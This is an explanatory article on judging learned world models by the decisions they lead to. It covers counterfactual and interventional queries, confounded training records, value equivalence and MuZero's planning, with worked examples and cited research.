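# Judging a world model's answers to "what if I acted differently" by the decisions they lead to

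## What does it mean to ask a world model "what if I acted differently"?

A world model is a learned model that predicts what will follow if an agent takes given actions from a given situation. The agent may be a robot arm, a driving system or a program that suggests treatments. The prediction may be video frames, a list of positions and speeds, or a compact numerical code that people can't read. Engineers build world models so that a machine can try actions out before taking them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the world in their minds and use them to simulate events before they happen. Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990 turned the idea into an algorithm that learned a model from real experience and planned with it.

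The term has since become loose. The Shanghai team sees no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts at least six different things called world models, including video generators and engines for making synthetic training data. For decisions, the relevant kind is a model that takes actions as input and predicts their consequences, a narrower sense that Yu and colleagues trace to model-based control.

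### A boat in a current

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) opens with a boat that picks a heading while a current it cannot see pushes it. A simplified version of this example can illustrate most of the vocabulary, which comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system uses rewards to learn which actions to take.

Suppose the boat is crossing a channel to a dock. Its *state* is its position, and its *action* at each step is a heading. A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action in each situation, such as "steer upstream whenever the boat is below the dock". A *reward* is a number that scores each step. Here, the boat earns 1 on docking and 0 at every earlier step. The *return* is the sum of rewards over an episode (here, one crossing), usually with later rewards discounted. In figures from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a discount factor of 0.99 per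 step makes a reward of 1 worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so a quicker crossing has a slightly higher return. The *value* of a state is the return the boat can expect from there under its policy. The value of a policy is its expected return over whole crossings.

The current is a *disturbance*, an unobserved influence on the outcome. Write s for the present state, a for the action, e for the disturbance and s' for the next state. Then one rule describes each step:

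s' = F(s, a, e)

All the randomness in the process comes from e. If the same boat takes the same heading from the same spot in the same current, it ends up in the same place.

### Three questions about the same boat

Suppose that on half of all days the current carries the boat 40 metres downstream, and on the other half there is no current. Steering straight across does not change this drift. Steering upstream moves the landing point 30 metres upstream on both kinds of day.

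*Prediction* means estimating what usually follows from the present state. It is written P(s' | s), the probability of each next state given the present one. These probabilities depend on who has been steering. If the usual skipper heads upstream on three crossings out of four, regardless of the current, the average landing point is 2.5 metres upstream of the dock. That average depends on the skipper's habits as much as on the water, so it is of little help to someone choosing a heading.

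An *interventional query* is a question about what would happen on average if an action were imposed, written P(s' | s, do(a')), where a' is the action. The "do" marks an action that somebody sets rather than one found in the records. Outcomes can differ between the two when a hidden cause influenced the recorded choice. If the upstream heading is imposed, the boat lands 30 metres above the dock on half the days and 10 metres below it on the rest, which averages to 10 metres above.

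Now suppose the crossing has already happened. The boat went straight and landed 40 metres downstream, so the current was running. Where would it have landed this morning had it steered upstream? That is an *individual counterfactual*:

F(s, a', e), with e held at the value it actually took

The Shanghai team describe the calculation in three steps: infer the hidden circumstances from what happened, replace the action, and predict again with those circumstances unchanged. For the boat, this gives 10 metres below the dock. The interventional average for the same heading was 10 metres above the dock, and both answers are correct.

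The gap also matters for judging the choice. Averaged over days, each heading misses the dock by 20 metres, so the two are equal under an interventional query. Yet on every crossing, one heading ends up 30 metres closer to the dock than the other. The same thing happens in medicine. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) describes a toy drug whose average effect is 0.5 and notes that its effect in a particular case is a separate quantity that can be very different.

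In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) arranges the three questions as levels, which he calls seeing, doing and imagining. A model that can answer questions at one level can also answer those below it, but not necessarily those above it. The boat's counterfactual was easy to answer only because the rule F was known, and ordinary records of crossings are not enough to determine that rule.

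### One word, several meanings

Researchers use the word "counterfactual" for more than one of these questions. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) described learning a policy from stored data alone as a matter of "counterfactual queries". Those queries are mostly interventional, since they concern how a different policy would perform. Yu and colleagues (2026) also use the word for an interventional question. Their "counterfactual action fidelity" measures whether a model gets P(s' | s, do(a')) right, although they condition on the whole history because a robot rarely sees the full state.

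Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, use an example from sport to distinguish what-if queries from hindsight queries. "What if I had taken a shot instead of making a pass?" is a what-if query. "I failed to score. What if I had taken a shot?" is a hindsight query, because it also takes account of the outcome. They show that an agent learning from its own experience can answer what-if queries from ordinary conditional probabilities, but still needs a causal model to answer hindsight queries.

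*Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an intermediate query, which conditions on the action a demonstrator actually chose but not on its outcome. The demonstrator's choice may reveal something about hidden conditions, so this query is narrower than a plain interventional one, but it still averages over many events. In computer vision, "counterfactual world modeling" can mean filling in masked parts of an image, which doesn't involve alternative actions.

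Readers are safest ignoring the label and checking what the method holds fixed. The query is interventional if the method averages over the disturbances that might occur, and an individual counterfactual if it keeps the disturbance that did occur.

### What planners, evaluators and learners ask

A *planner* is a procedure that compares candidate action sequences by their predicted results and picks one. For the boat, it might feed a few hundred sequences of headings into the world model. Each produces a *rollout*, here the predicted series of positions. The planner adds up the predicted rewards for each rollout, steers the first heading of the best sequence, and repeats the process a minute later from the boat's new position. The planner chooses before any of the actions are taken, so there is no realised current to hold fixed, and the query is interventional. Model-based reinforcement learning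 can make the same query many times to train a policy on the model's rollouts, which are easier to produce than real crossings.

Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026) object in *WhatIf* that this leaves something out, because decisions are comparisons and a conventional world model predicts the future of each action separately. Separate predictions determine the expected gain from switching actions, but not how often the switch would do harm in the same situation. Switching the boat from straight to upstream, for example, gains nothing on average but leaves it 30 metres worse off on half the days. This makes no difference to a planner that only maximises expected return, but a doctor deciding whether to change a treatment might well want to know. The objection therefore has force where harm to an individual matters more than a shortfall in the average.

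*Off-policy evaluation* estimates the return of one policy, the *target policy*, from data recorded under another, the *behaviour policy*. For example, a hospital might use records of how its doctors treated patients to estimate how well a new treatment rule would work before anyone follows it. Parbhoo, Joshi and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Generalizing Off-Policy Evaluation From a Causal Perspective For Sequential Decision-Making*, point out that the standard task is to predict whether new patients will do better under treatment A than under treatment B, which is an interventional query about a population. Estimating whether a particular patient would have improved under the other treatment is a separate task that requires an individual counterfactual, and they argue that the field should address it too.

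In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) used individual counterfactuals to find episodes in which a learned policy would probably have produced a very different outcome from the recorded one. Experts could then review those episodes by hand, which an average over all patients would not have let them identify. Oberst and Sontag demonstrated the method on a synthetic model of sepsis treatment.

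Individual counterfactuals are especially useful for *credit assignment*, which means working out how much each past action contributed to an outcome. In an example from *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Alice wins a football game because she happens to have a strong teammate. A simple learning rule reinforces everything she did, including her bad passes. A better rule has to separate her play from her luck, much as the boat's owner has to separate the heading from the current. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) describes the task as taking the observed trajectory, changing an action, holding all other factors fixed and seeing what happens to the outcome.

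Much credit assignment works without full counterfactuals. A common tool is the advantage, which is the expected return of taking an action in a state minus the policy's expected return from that state. It is an average, and Li and colleagues note that it cannot capture what would have happened in a specific trajectory. They also classify several well-known methods as not grounded in counterfactuals in Pearl's sense, including some whose papers have "counterfactual" in the title.

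### Judging an answer that nobody can check

No record contains the true answer to an individual counterfactual. In Pearl's example of a drug trial, nobody can re-run the experiment on the people who took the drug to see how they would have fared without it. Similarly, the boat cannot repeat this morning's crossing in the same current. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* calls the evaluation of such models "highly problematic" for this reason.

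Interventional queries are easier to check in principle, since someone could impose the heading on many days and average the results. In practice, there are too many alternatives to test. Eight headings at each of twenty steps make about a billion billion sequences, and the records contain only the few that somebody tried. Trying the others may be expensive or dangerous, which is the reason Levine and colleagues give for learning from stored data.

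Simulators are the main exception. A simulator can return to the same state, replay the same random numbers and run a different action, so we can compare both outcomes. For real robots, Yu and colleagues suggest approximations such as carefully resetting the objects on a table, but this doesn't work for patients or traffic.

So researchers often judge a world model by its *downstream performance*, meaning how well the decisions made with it turn out in the real environment or a trusted simulator. The procedure is simple enough. Fix a planner or learning algorithm, give it the model, let the resulting policy act, and record the return it actually earns. Yu and colleagues call the gain over a baseline policy the lift:

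Lift = J(policy obtained with the model) − J(baseline policy)

J is the expected return in the real environment. They place this test at the top of an eight-level ladder of evidence. The lowest four levels assess the model's output, for instance whether a video looks real or matches a recorded future. The fifth is the first to test whether changing the action changes the prediction correctly. They do not claim that every model needs evidence from the higher levels. A video generator meant for making videos can fairly be judged on its videos.

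For credit assignment, the equivalent test is whether a policy trained on the credits learns faster or ends up better. This test is less direct, because a policy can improve even when some of the individual answers used to train it were wrong.

A more accurate model can also have worse downstream performance. Suppose that three headings would truly miss the dock by 10, 15 and 60 metres on average. One model predicts 60, 65 and 110. It is wrong by 50 metres every time, but a planner that uses it still picks the best heading. Another model predicts 10, 9 and 60. Its average error is only two metres, because it is exact on two headings and six metres out on the other, but the planner now picks the 15-metre heading. The *selection regret*, which is how much worse the true result of the chosen plan is than that of the best plan available, is zero for the first model and five metres for the second.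 Five metres is a nuisance at a dock, but if a reef lay along that heading and the model's six-metre error put the predicted track just clear of it, the boat could sink.

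## When can recorded data show what untried actions would have done?

Most world models learn from records of somebody else's decisions. The boat's model might learn from a year of crossings by the regular skipper, and a planner might then use it to predict the results of headings the skipper seldom chose. The records can support a correct prediction under two conditions. The first is *coverage*, which means the records include the action in question, taken in situations like the present one. The second is the absence of *confounding*, which means no hidden factor influenced both the recorded action and its outcome.

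*Counterfactual World Models* proves that ordinary training is enough when both conditions hold. With enough data, a model that minimises squared error on the records will predict the average outcome of imposing an action in a given situation. If either condition fails, the model can fit the records perfectly and still be wrong about what imposing an action would do.

Confounding cannot arise if the recorded decisions depended only on the model's inputs and independent random variation. An autopilot that steers from the same camera images as the model meets this requirement even though nobody measures the current, but a skipper who feels the current and steers against it does not. Even without confounding, the records may not cover every action. If the autopilot never turns hard, they contain no evidence about hard turns. Searching the records can reveal such gaps, but it cannot confirm that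 confounding is absent, which requires knowing how the decisions were made.

### A helpful drug that looks harmful

Suppose a hospital has records of 200 patients, half of them severely ill. Its doctors gave a drug mostly to the severe cases.

| Patients | Given the drug | Deaths | Not given the drug | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Mild | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
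| All | 100 | 33 (33%) | 100 | 18 (18%) |

The drug lowers the death rate in both groups. But a model trained only on who got the drug and who died predicts that 33% of patients die with it and 18% without it, because the doctors gave it to the patients most likely to die. If everyone got the drug, 22.5% would die (the average of 40% and 5%), compared with 30% if no one got it. A planner that relied on this model would withhold the drug, with a selection regret of 7.5 percentage points, or 15 deaths among 200 patients.

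More records of the same kind would only make the 33% and 18% more precise. Without the severity column, the records would look exactly like those of a hospital that assigned a truly harmful drug by coin toss, so no algorithm could tell the two hospitals apart. This problem is a concern for any treatment policy learned from hospital records, including policies for sepsis.

If the records do include severity, the correction is simple. Write x for the treatment, y for the outcome and z for severity:

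P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(z) P(y | x, z), summed over the values of z

This is the backdoor adjustment, which averages the death rates within the severity groups, weighted by group size. An equivalent method weights each patient by one over their chance of receiving the treatment they got. A treated severe patient then counts as 1.25 patients and a treated mild patient as 5, which gives 45 deaths in 200, again 22.5%. Because so few mild patients were treated, each one has a large effect on the estimate. One more death among those 20 would have raised it to 25%. If no mild patient had received the drug, neither method would work.

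### Confounding that comes from the model's design

Sometimes the records contain the confounder, but the engineers leave it out of the model. Predicting every future camera image is slow, so some models skip the intermediate observations and predict only the rewards from a planned series of actions. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) showed that this shortcut can mislead a planner, because anything the behaviour policy used to choose its actions acts as a confounder if the model does not receive it.

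In one example, an agent can stay at home for a reward of 0.6 or visit a forest, where it meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal probability. Hugging earns 1 with the teddy and −0.5 with the grizzly, and running away earns 0. An agent that visits the forest does best by hugging only teddies, which earns 0.5 on average, so it should stay at home. Suppose a reward model is trained on the records of an agent that already knows which bears to hug. In those records, "visit the forest, then hug" earns close to 1, but always hugging after visiting the forest would earn only 0.25 on average. A planner that uses this model therefore goes to the forest when it should stay at home.

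The remedy is to record the action the agent intended and give it to the model along with the action the agent executed. The agent chooses its intended action based on everything it sees, and a random draw occasionally replaces that action with another. For a given intention, only chance decides which action the agent executes, so confounding disappears. The random replacements also provide coverage, because the agent sometimes hugs when it intended to run. The model can learn that hugging earns 1 after an intention to hug and −0.5 after an intention to run. It correctly values "always hug" at 0.25 and "do as intended" at 0.5, both below the value of staying at home.

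In the 2020 experiments, a planner kept choosing the forest when it used the uncorrected model, but solved the task when it used the corrected one. The uncorrected model also led to lower scores in a small version of Pac-Man. In a 3D maze with food placed at random on one of two sides, rollouts from the corrected model contained food about half the time, as they should, while rollouts from the uncorrected model contained it too often.

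The method protects against changes in the policy, but not against other changes in the environment. Engineers can use it only if they control the agent while it produces the data, because they can't add random replacements to existing data, such as ten years of hospital records.

### Mistaking one's own choice for evidence

A related error arises when the same model both predicts and acts. A *sequence model*, such as a language model, learns to predict the next item in a recorded sequence. If the sequences contain an expert's actions and their results, the model can act by sampling the expert's likely next action and carrying it out. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why this can fail.

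Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes. In the recordings, an expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so the model learns that P(prize | box 1) = 1. The model then has to choose without information about where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random, adds that choice to the sequence, and predicts the prize with certainty, as it would have done for box 2. The correct figure is P(prize | do(box 1)) = 1/2, because a random choice is not evidence of where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake of treating it as evidence a self-delusion.

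Feedback from the environment doesn't always correct an agent that counts its own choices as an expert's. In the second example from Ortega and colleagues, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The recorded expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the agent tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, to a third of what they were. But the agent also counts its own choice as an expert's, which multiplies those odds by six, so they double after a loss. In two of the three sample runs that Ortega and colleagues printed, the agent settled on a wrong machine. When they treated its past actions as interventions, it mostly played the best machine by the end of all three.

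The correction drops the agent's own actions as evidence about the hidden situation and keeps their results:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

Here θ is the hidden situation, a is the agent's action, and o is the result. The uncorrected version has an extra factor, P(a | θ), the probability that an expert in situation θ would have chosen a.

To train this behaviour into a model, Ortega and colleagues let it act and ask an expert at each step what the right action would have been. The training penalty depends on how much probability the model gave to the expert's answer. The expert must be present during training and know the hidden situation. Stored demonstrations are not enough, because a recording can't be used after the model chooses differently from the demonstrator. Switching to another recording that starts with the model's choice might also switch the hidden situation. Even a dataset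 with every possible sequence would have this problem, which they considered open in 2021.

The delusion matters little when observations soon reveal the hidden situation, but it matters more in an ambiguous conversation, where a language model can treat its own earlier guess as if it came from someone who knew the situation.

### Familiar actions in unfamiliar situations

Records can contain every relevant action and every relevant situation and still lack the combination a planner asks about. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, demonstrate this with Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. In the demonstrations, an agent far from the block nearly always moves towards it. A model can therefore predict the next position quite well without using the action at all. What it learns is close to

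P(s' | s) = Σ P(s' | s, a) π(a | s), summed over actions a

where π is the demonstrator's policy. This is the plain prediction from the boat example, which depends on who is steering. When Nam and colleagues asked a model trained on Push-T to plan for a new goal, avoiding the block, it performed poorly, although the task needed only familiar movements in familiar places. They also changed the action while holding the situation fixed. Across four environments, the predictions changed less in regions where the goal tightly constrained the demonstrator's behaviour.

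A larger model does not solve this. Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, measure how much information the action adds about the next state once the current state is known. They prove that the amount of this information in the data limits how much of it any model can show on data of the same kind. If a skipper always takes the same heading from a given spot, the limit there is zero.

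More varied data can show more about untried actions. Bateman and colleagues added 500 episodes to 3,000 expert demonstrations of Push-T, choosing episodes that revealed effects of actions the demonstrations covered poorly. When tested on the actions of a weak imitation policy, the resulting model tracked the robot's pusher as accurately as a model trained on 300,000 expert episodes. The gain was smaller for a policy that pushed the block away from its target. On that policy's actions, the model only approached the accuracy of one trained on 19,000 expert episodes.

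Other recent results also suggest that world models benefit from data with more varied actions. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) reports that broader action coverage made all six robotic world models it tested follow new actions more accurately. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) compares equal amounts of data from an early, more varied version of a robot policy and from its final version. The early data, which included failures, produced a model with lower prediction error on both tasks. *pico-WAM* (2026) mixes demonstrations with added branches that try other actions.

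Complete coverage is unrealistic, but it isn't always necessary. If an object's next position depends on only a few variables, the records need to cover only combinations of those few. Far from the block, for instance, a step to the left has the same effect almost everywhere. When Nam and colleagues gave models the true positions instead of images, planning still worked well on new goals that involved free movement. It got worse on goals that involved contact between objects, where prediction errors often grew by a factor of ten to a thousand. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that even ordinary actions can fall outside the data's coverage, because the physical conditions may change after data collection ends.

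### Training for actions the behaviour policy avoided

When collecting new data is too expensive, another option is to make better use of the rare actions already in the records. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2022) developed a method for this, called GALILEO, in *Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning*.

They illustrate the problem with a ball that a controller tries to keep at a height of 62.5. The true rule is that the next height equals the present height plus the push, with some noise. The controller's push is about a fifteenth of the distance to the target, so if the push is a, the present height is roughly 62.5 − 15a. The records therefore also fit another rule, in which the next height is 62.5 − 14a. Under that rule, a stronger upward push makes the ball go lower. A model trained in the standard way predicted this reversed effect because the controller had almost never tried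 two different pushes at the same height, even though nothing was hidden from the model.

If engineers knew the target policy in advance, they could give more weight to the records that resemble its behaviour, much as the treated mild patients counted five times. A planner may come up with any policy, however. Chen and colleagues therefore train against the worst case:

minimise over models M, maximise over policies β: E[w(x, a) × error of M on (x, a, x')]

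The weight w(x, a) says how often policy β would meet situation x and take action a, relative to the behaviour policy, and x' is the next state. An imaginary opponent keeps choosing the policy for which the model predicts worst, and the model then improves on that policy's cases. Running the opponent's policies in the real world would defeat the purpose, so GALILEO approximates their effect in a loop:

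1. Train an imitation of the behaviour policy, once, at the start.
2. Run it inside the current model to produce artificial records.
3. Train two classifiers to tell real records from artificial ones. One sees the situation and the action, and the other also sees the next state. The difference between their scores indicates how realistic the predicted next state is.
4. Update the model so that its predictions look more realistic, with extra weight on real records that it handles badly or whose outcomes vary a lot. Then return to step 2.

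Chen and colleagues tested GALILEO on a large food-delivery platform. The platform's staff paid couriers higher allowances when couriers were scarce, so a standard model predicted that higher allowances reduce the supply of couriers. A planner that relied on it would have cancelled all allowances. GALILEO predicted the opposite, and data from randomised trials supported its ranking of the effects. In live tests in six cities, a policy planned with GALILEO raised supply by a modest 0.14 to 1.63 percentage points over the existing policy.

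The method's derivation assumes that the behaviour policy had some chance of taking every action in every situation, so the method can give more weight to rarely tried actions but can't make up for a lack of data on untried ones. It also assumes that the model's inputs include everything the staff based their decisions on. On simulated robots, none of the models Chen and colleagues compared produced reasonable policies from 1,000-step rollouts. With rollouts of 10 to 40 steps, GALILEO did best on average, but every method failed on HalfCheetah, a running robot, which stood still or went backwards.

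### Measuring the response to a changed action

Average prediction error can hide these failures, because a model that ignores actions still scores well wherever the actions are predictable. In November 2026, Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, proposed a direct test, the *action perturbation* (AP) metric. They run a series of actions in a simulator, return to the starting state, change the first action slightly and run the rest as before. Let Δ be the true difference between the two results and Δ̂ the difference the model predicts. Then

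AP = ‖Δ̂ − Δ‖ / ‖Δ‖

A score of 0 means the model predicts the effect of the change exactly. A model that ignores the change scores 1, and a model that scores above 1 does worse than that. The average gives more weight to changes with larger true effects. A constant error in the predicted position cancels out in the subtraction, so it doesn't affect the score.

Gaggar and colleagues applied the test to TD-MPC2, a published world model and planner for robot control. They froze all of it except the dynamics head, the part that predicts the next internal state from the present one and the action. They then retrained three versions of the head on 100,000 interactions each. One version learned from expert demonstrations, another from demonstrations with random noise added to the actions, and the last from an even sweep of the workspace. The tests used 50 fixed trajectories in each of two simulated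 tasks, pushing a cube to a goal and inserting a peg into a box. These are the scores five steps after the change:

| Training data | Push: state error | Push: AP | Peg: state error | Peg: AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 0.039 | 0.72 | 0.154 | 1.39 |
| Demonstrations with noise | 0.033 | 0.62 | 0.120 | 0.75 |
| Even sweep | 0.135 | 2.28 | 0.218 | 1.53 |

Gaggar and colleagues describe the state errors of the two demonstration-based versions as similar. They report that noise improved action sensitivity by about 16% for pushing and 48% for the peg, though the rounded scores in the table give 14% and 46%. The peg task is the clearest example of what state error can miss, because the version trained on plain demonstrations predicted the effect of a changed action worse than if it had ignored the change.

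The even sweep covered the most space but did worst on every measure. Gaggar and colleagues attribute this to data spread too thinly, and the test trajectories came from a competent policy that visits only part of the workspace. Noise did not help at every distance from the change. In the pushing task, the model trained with noise did worse than the one trained on plain demonstrations both one step after the change (1.31 against 0.76) and ten steps after.

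The evidence comes from two simulated tasks, and the metric needs exact resets that real robots can't perform. Gaggar and colleagues don't establish how action sensitivity relates to planning, so it is unknown whether a planner using the noise-trained version would move more cubes to the goal.

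## How can a model that predicts wrongly still choose the right action?

The boat model that was 50 metres out on every heading still led to the best choice, because equal errors don't change the order of the options. An error can also be harmless because it concerns something that doesn't affect the return. For example, a boat's model could get the colour of every passing ferry wrong without making the steering worse. *Value equivalence* makes this idea exact by requiring a model to give the same value updates as the real environment for a chosen set of policies and value functions, whatever else it gets wrong.

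### What the model has to get right

Many algorithms work out how good a state is by improving a guess step by step. Take a policy π and a function v that gives each state a number, such as a first guess at its value. The *Bellman update* replaces the number for state s with

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s')]

Here π chooses the action a, r is the reward and γ is the discount factor. The new number is the average immediate reward plus the discounted average of v over the next states. Repeating the update from any starting guess leads to the policy's *value function*, which gives the true value of every state under that policy. A planner with only a model computes the update using the model's rewards and probabilities instead. T̃_π denotes this version.

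Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define a model as value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if

T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in V

The definition compares only the averages that come out of the update, so a model can satisfy it with wrong probabilities.

Suppose an action leads to state 1 with probability 0.1 and to state 2 with probability 0.9, but a model swaps the two probabilities. If both states are worth 10, the next state is worth 10 on average under either set of probabilities, so the value update is exact.

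Now suppose that state 2 also carries a cost of 1, which v left out. The true expected cost of the action is 0.9, but the model predicts 0.1. If another action leads to a state worth 10 at a guaranteed cost of 0.5, a planner using the model picks the wrong action, with a selection regret of 0.4. The model hasn't changed, so whether its error is acceptable depends on what is being valued, and an engineer who adds a new cost to an old model may turn a harmless error into a harmful one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this kind of model a task-relevant misspecification, since it can be right about values and wrong about what anyone would observe.

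### Adding policies and functions

Each policy or function added to the sets can only rule models out. In the example, any split of probability between the two states is acceptable with only the first function (10 for both states). Adding the cost function (0 and 1) leaves only the true split. A third function would then change nothing, because every function on two states is a weighted sum of those two. Grimm and colleagues prove that, in general, a new function restricts the models further only if it isn't a weighted sum of functions already in the set.

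They also give a bound on how much freedom remains. With |S| states and |A| actions, m policies and k functions that are independent in this sense leave at most

|S| (|S||A| − mk)

free numbers in the model's transition probabilities. Take 100 states and 4 actions. A model without restrictions has 39,600 free numbers. Four policies and ten functions leave up to 36,000 of them, while four policies and 100 functions leave none, so that only a perfect model passes.

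The freedom is useful when the model is too small to represent the whole environment. Standard training looks for the model that makes the recorded transitions most likely, and Grimm and colleagues prove that it can pass over a value-equivalent model that was available. For instance, let three next states have true probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and be worth 0, 10 and 10, an average of 5. Suppose a very limited model can represent only two alternatives:

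| | Worth 0 | Worth 10 | Worth 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Model A | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 6 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 5 |

Standard training picks model A, which is closer to the true frequencies. Model B is far off on two of the three states, but it gives the right value.

### Keeping only the value functions

The 2020 definition leaves engineers to choose the functions. If they choose too few, the planner may use one that the model gets wrong, and if they include all of them, only a perfect model qualifies. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, removed the choice. They required the model and the environment to agree after k updates in a row instead of one, and let k grow without limit. Because repeated updates lead to the policy's value function from any starting point, the starting functions drop out, and the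 condition becomes

ṽ_π = v_π for every π in Π

where ṽ_π is the value function of π in the model. This is *proper* value equivalence. Many different models can satisfy it even when Π contains every possible policy, and a policy that is optimal in any of them is also optimal in the environment. Grimm and colleagues show that matching the deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state, is enough for this guarantee.

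In a gridworld of four connected rooms, one properly value-equivalent model contained many diagonal moves that the environment doesn't allow. Its errors balanced out, so every policy still had its true value.

The guarantee can fail if Π omits even one deterministic policy. If that policy is the only optimal one, the model may underestimate its value, and the planner may choose a worse policy. An environment with 100 states and 4 actions has about 10^60 deterministic policies, so no practical method can match them all.

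### Training a model on values

*Value-aware model learning* puts the idea into the training objective. It penalizes the model by the squared difference between the average value of the next state under the model and the average value in the environment. If the penalty is zero, the model's Bellman update for that value function is exact.

Neither average is directly available during training. The record contains one real next state, and algorithms usually draw one next state from the model and compare the values of the two states. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, proved that this shortcut can select the wrong model when the model's predictions are random. On average, it adds the variance of the model's predicted values to the penalty, so it favours models whose predictions vary too little.

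Suppose that the next state is worth 10 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, an average of 7. For a model that puts probability q on the better state, the average penalty is

(10q − 7)² + 100q(1 − q) + 21

The first term is the error that should count, the second is the model's variance, and the third, 21, comes from chance in the environment. The correct model, with q = 0.7, scores 0 + 21 + 21 = 42. A model that always predicts the better state scores 9 + 0 + 21 = 30. Lower scores are better, so training favors the second model, which values the state at 10.

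Voelcker and colleagues correct this by estimating the middle term and subtracting it. The correct model then scores 21 and the overconfident one scores 30. Estimating the variance requires at least two predictions from the same starting point. A model can always generate these, whereas the environment seldom returns to the same state.

The correction doesn't fully fix algorithms that also use the same penalty to train the value function. Even with a perfect model, 42% of comparisons in this example would be between a good state and a bad one, and training would pull their estimated values closer together. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend training the model with the corrected penalty and the value function with an ordinary method.

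A model that always predicts a single next state avoids the variance problem. Even in a random environment, it can give exact one-step updates if it can predict a state whose value equals the average value of the possible next states. Voelcker and colleagues prove that such a state exists when the states form a connected space and values and transitions vary continuously. However, many algorithms also train the model to predict the next state's numerical code, which can conflict with predicting the right value. Suppose a gust carries a boat past one side of a rock or the other. The average of the two positions is on the rock, where the value is very different from the average of the two positions' values.

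In experiments on small, randomly generated problems, the corrected penalty gave the most accurate values except in nearly deterministic environments. On seven simulated tasks with a humanoid and a dog, the correction clearly helped on the humanoid tasks when the penalty also trained the value function, but it mattered less for the dog. Stochastic models did better than deterministic ones on the dog tasks, even though the simulator is deterministic.

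### MuZero, a model that never predicts the board

MuZero is the best-known algorithm built on this principle. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced it as a successor to AlphaZero, which searched ahead using the true rules of each game. MuZero has to learn a substitute for those rules. One network turns the current board or screen into a *hidden state*, a list of numbers with no fixed meaning. A second takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A third estimates a hidden state's value and produces a *policy prior*, which gives each action a probability before any search.

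In training, MuZero takes a recorded stretch of play, starts from the hidden state of the first screen, and applies the recorded actions in the model for a few steps. At each step it compares three predictions with their targets:

- **Reward:** the reward the agent actually received.
- **Value:** the rewards over the next several steps, plus the search's estimate of the value after them.
- **Policy:** the proportion of the search that went to each action when the agent made its real decision.

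Nothing in training compares the hidden state with the screen that followed, so the agent can, in the 2019 paper's words, "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning".

Grimm and colleagues showed in 2021 that a simplified form of this training limits the proper value-equivalence error, but only for the policy that collects the data, not for all deterministic policies. When they also trained MuZero on the value functions of its own past policies, its median score on 57 Atari games improved slightly.

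### How the policy prior covers for the model

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how far the model could be trusted beyond that one policy. They trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards the model predicted for a series of actions with the rewards the environment gave. The errors were close to zero for short series but grew with length, even for the policy that had collected the data. They also grew as the actions became less likely under that policy.

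In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agent learned later. This directly limits planning, because a search can't find a better policy if the model doesn't score it higher.

He and colleagues then removed the policy prior, so that the search treated all actions alike, and replaced the value network with random rollouts in the model. This search worked somewhat in Cart Pole, but far less well than the same search with the true rules. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When they restored the prior, planning did better than the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

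The prior helps because of the way MuZero chooses which action to examine next. At each hidden state z, the search picks the action with the highest

Q(z, a) + c · π(a | z) · √N(z) / (1 + N(z, a))

Q is the action's estimated return so far, π is the prior, N counts visits, and c sets how much the prior matters. An action with a low prior gets few visits unless its estimated return is high. Since the prior imitates the policy that produced the data, the search mostly stays where the model has training examples. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues found smaller value errors along the search paths when the search used the prior than when it didn't. However, a search that stays close to familiar actions has less room to improve on them.

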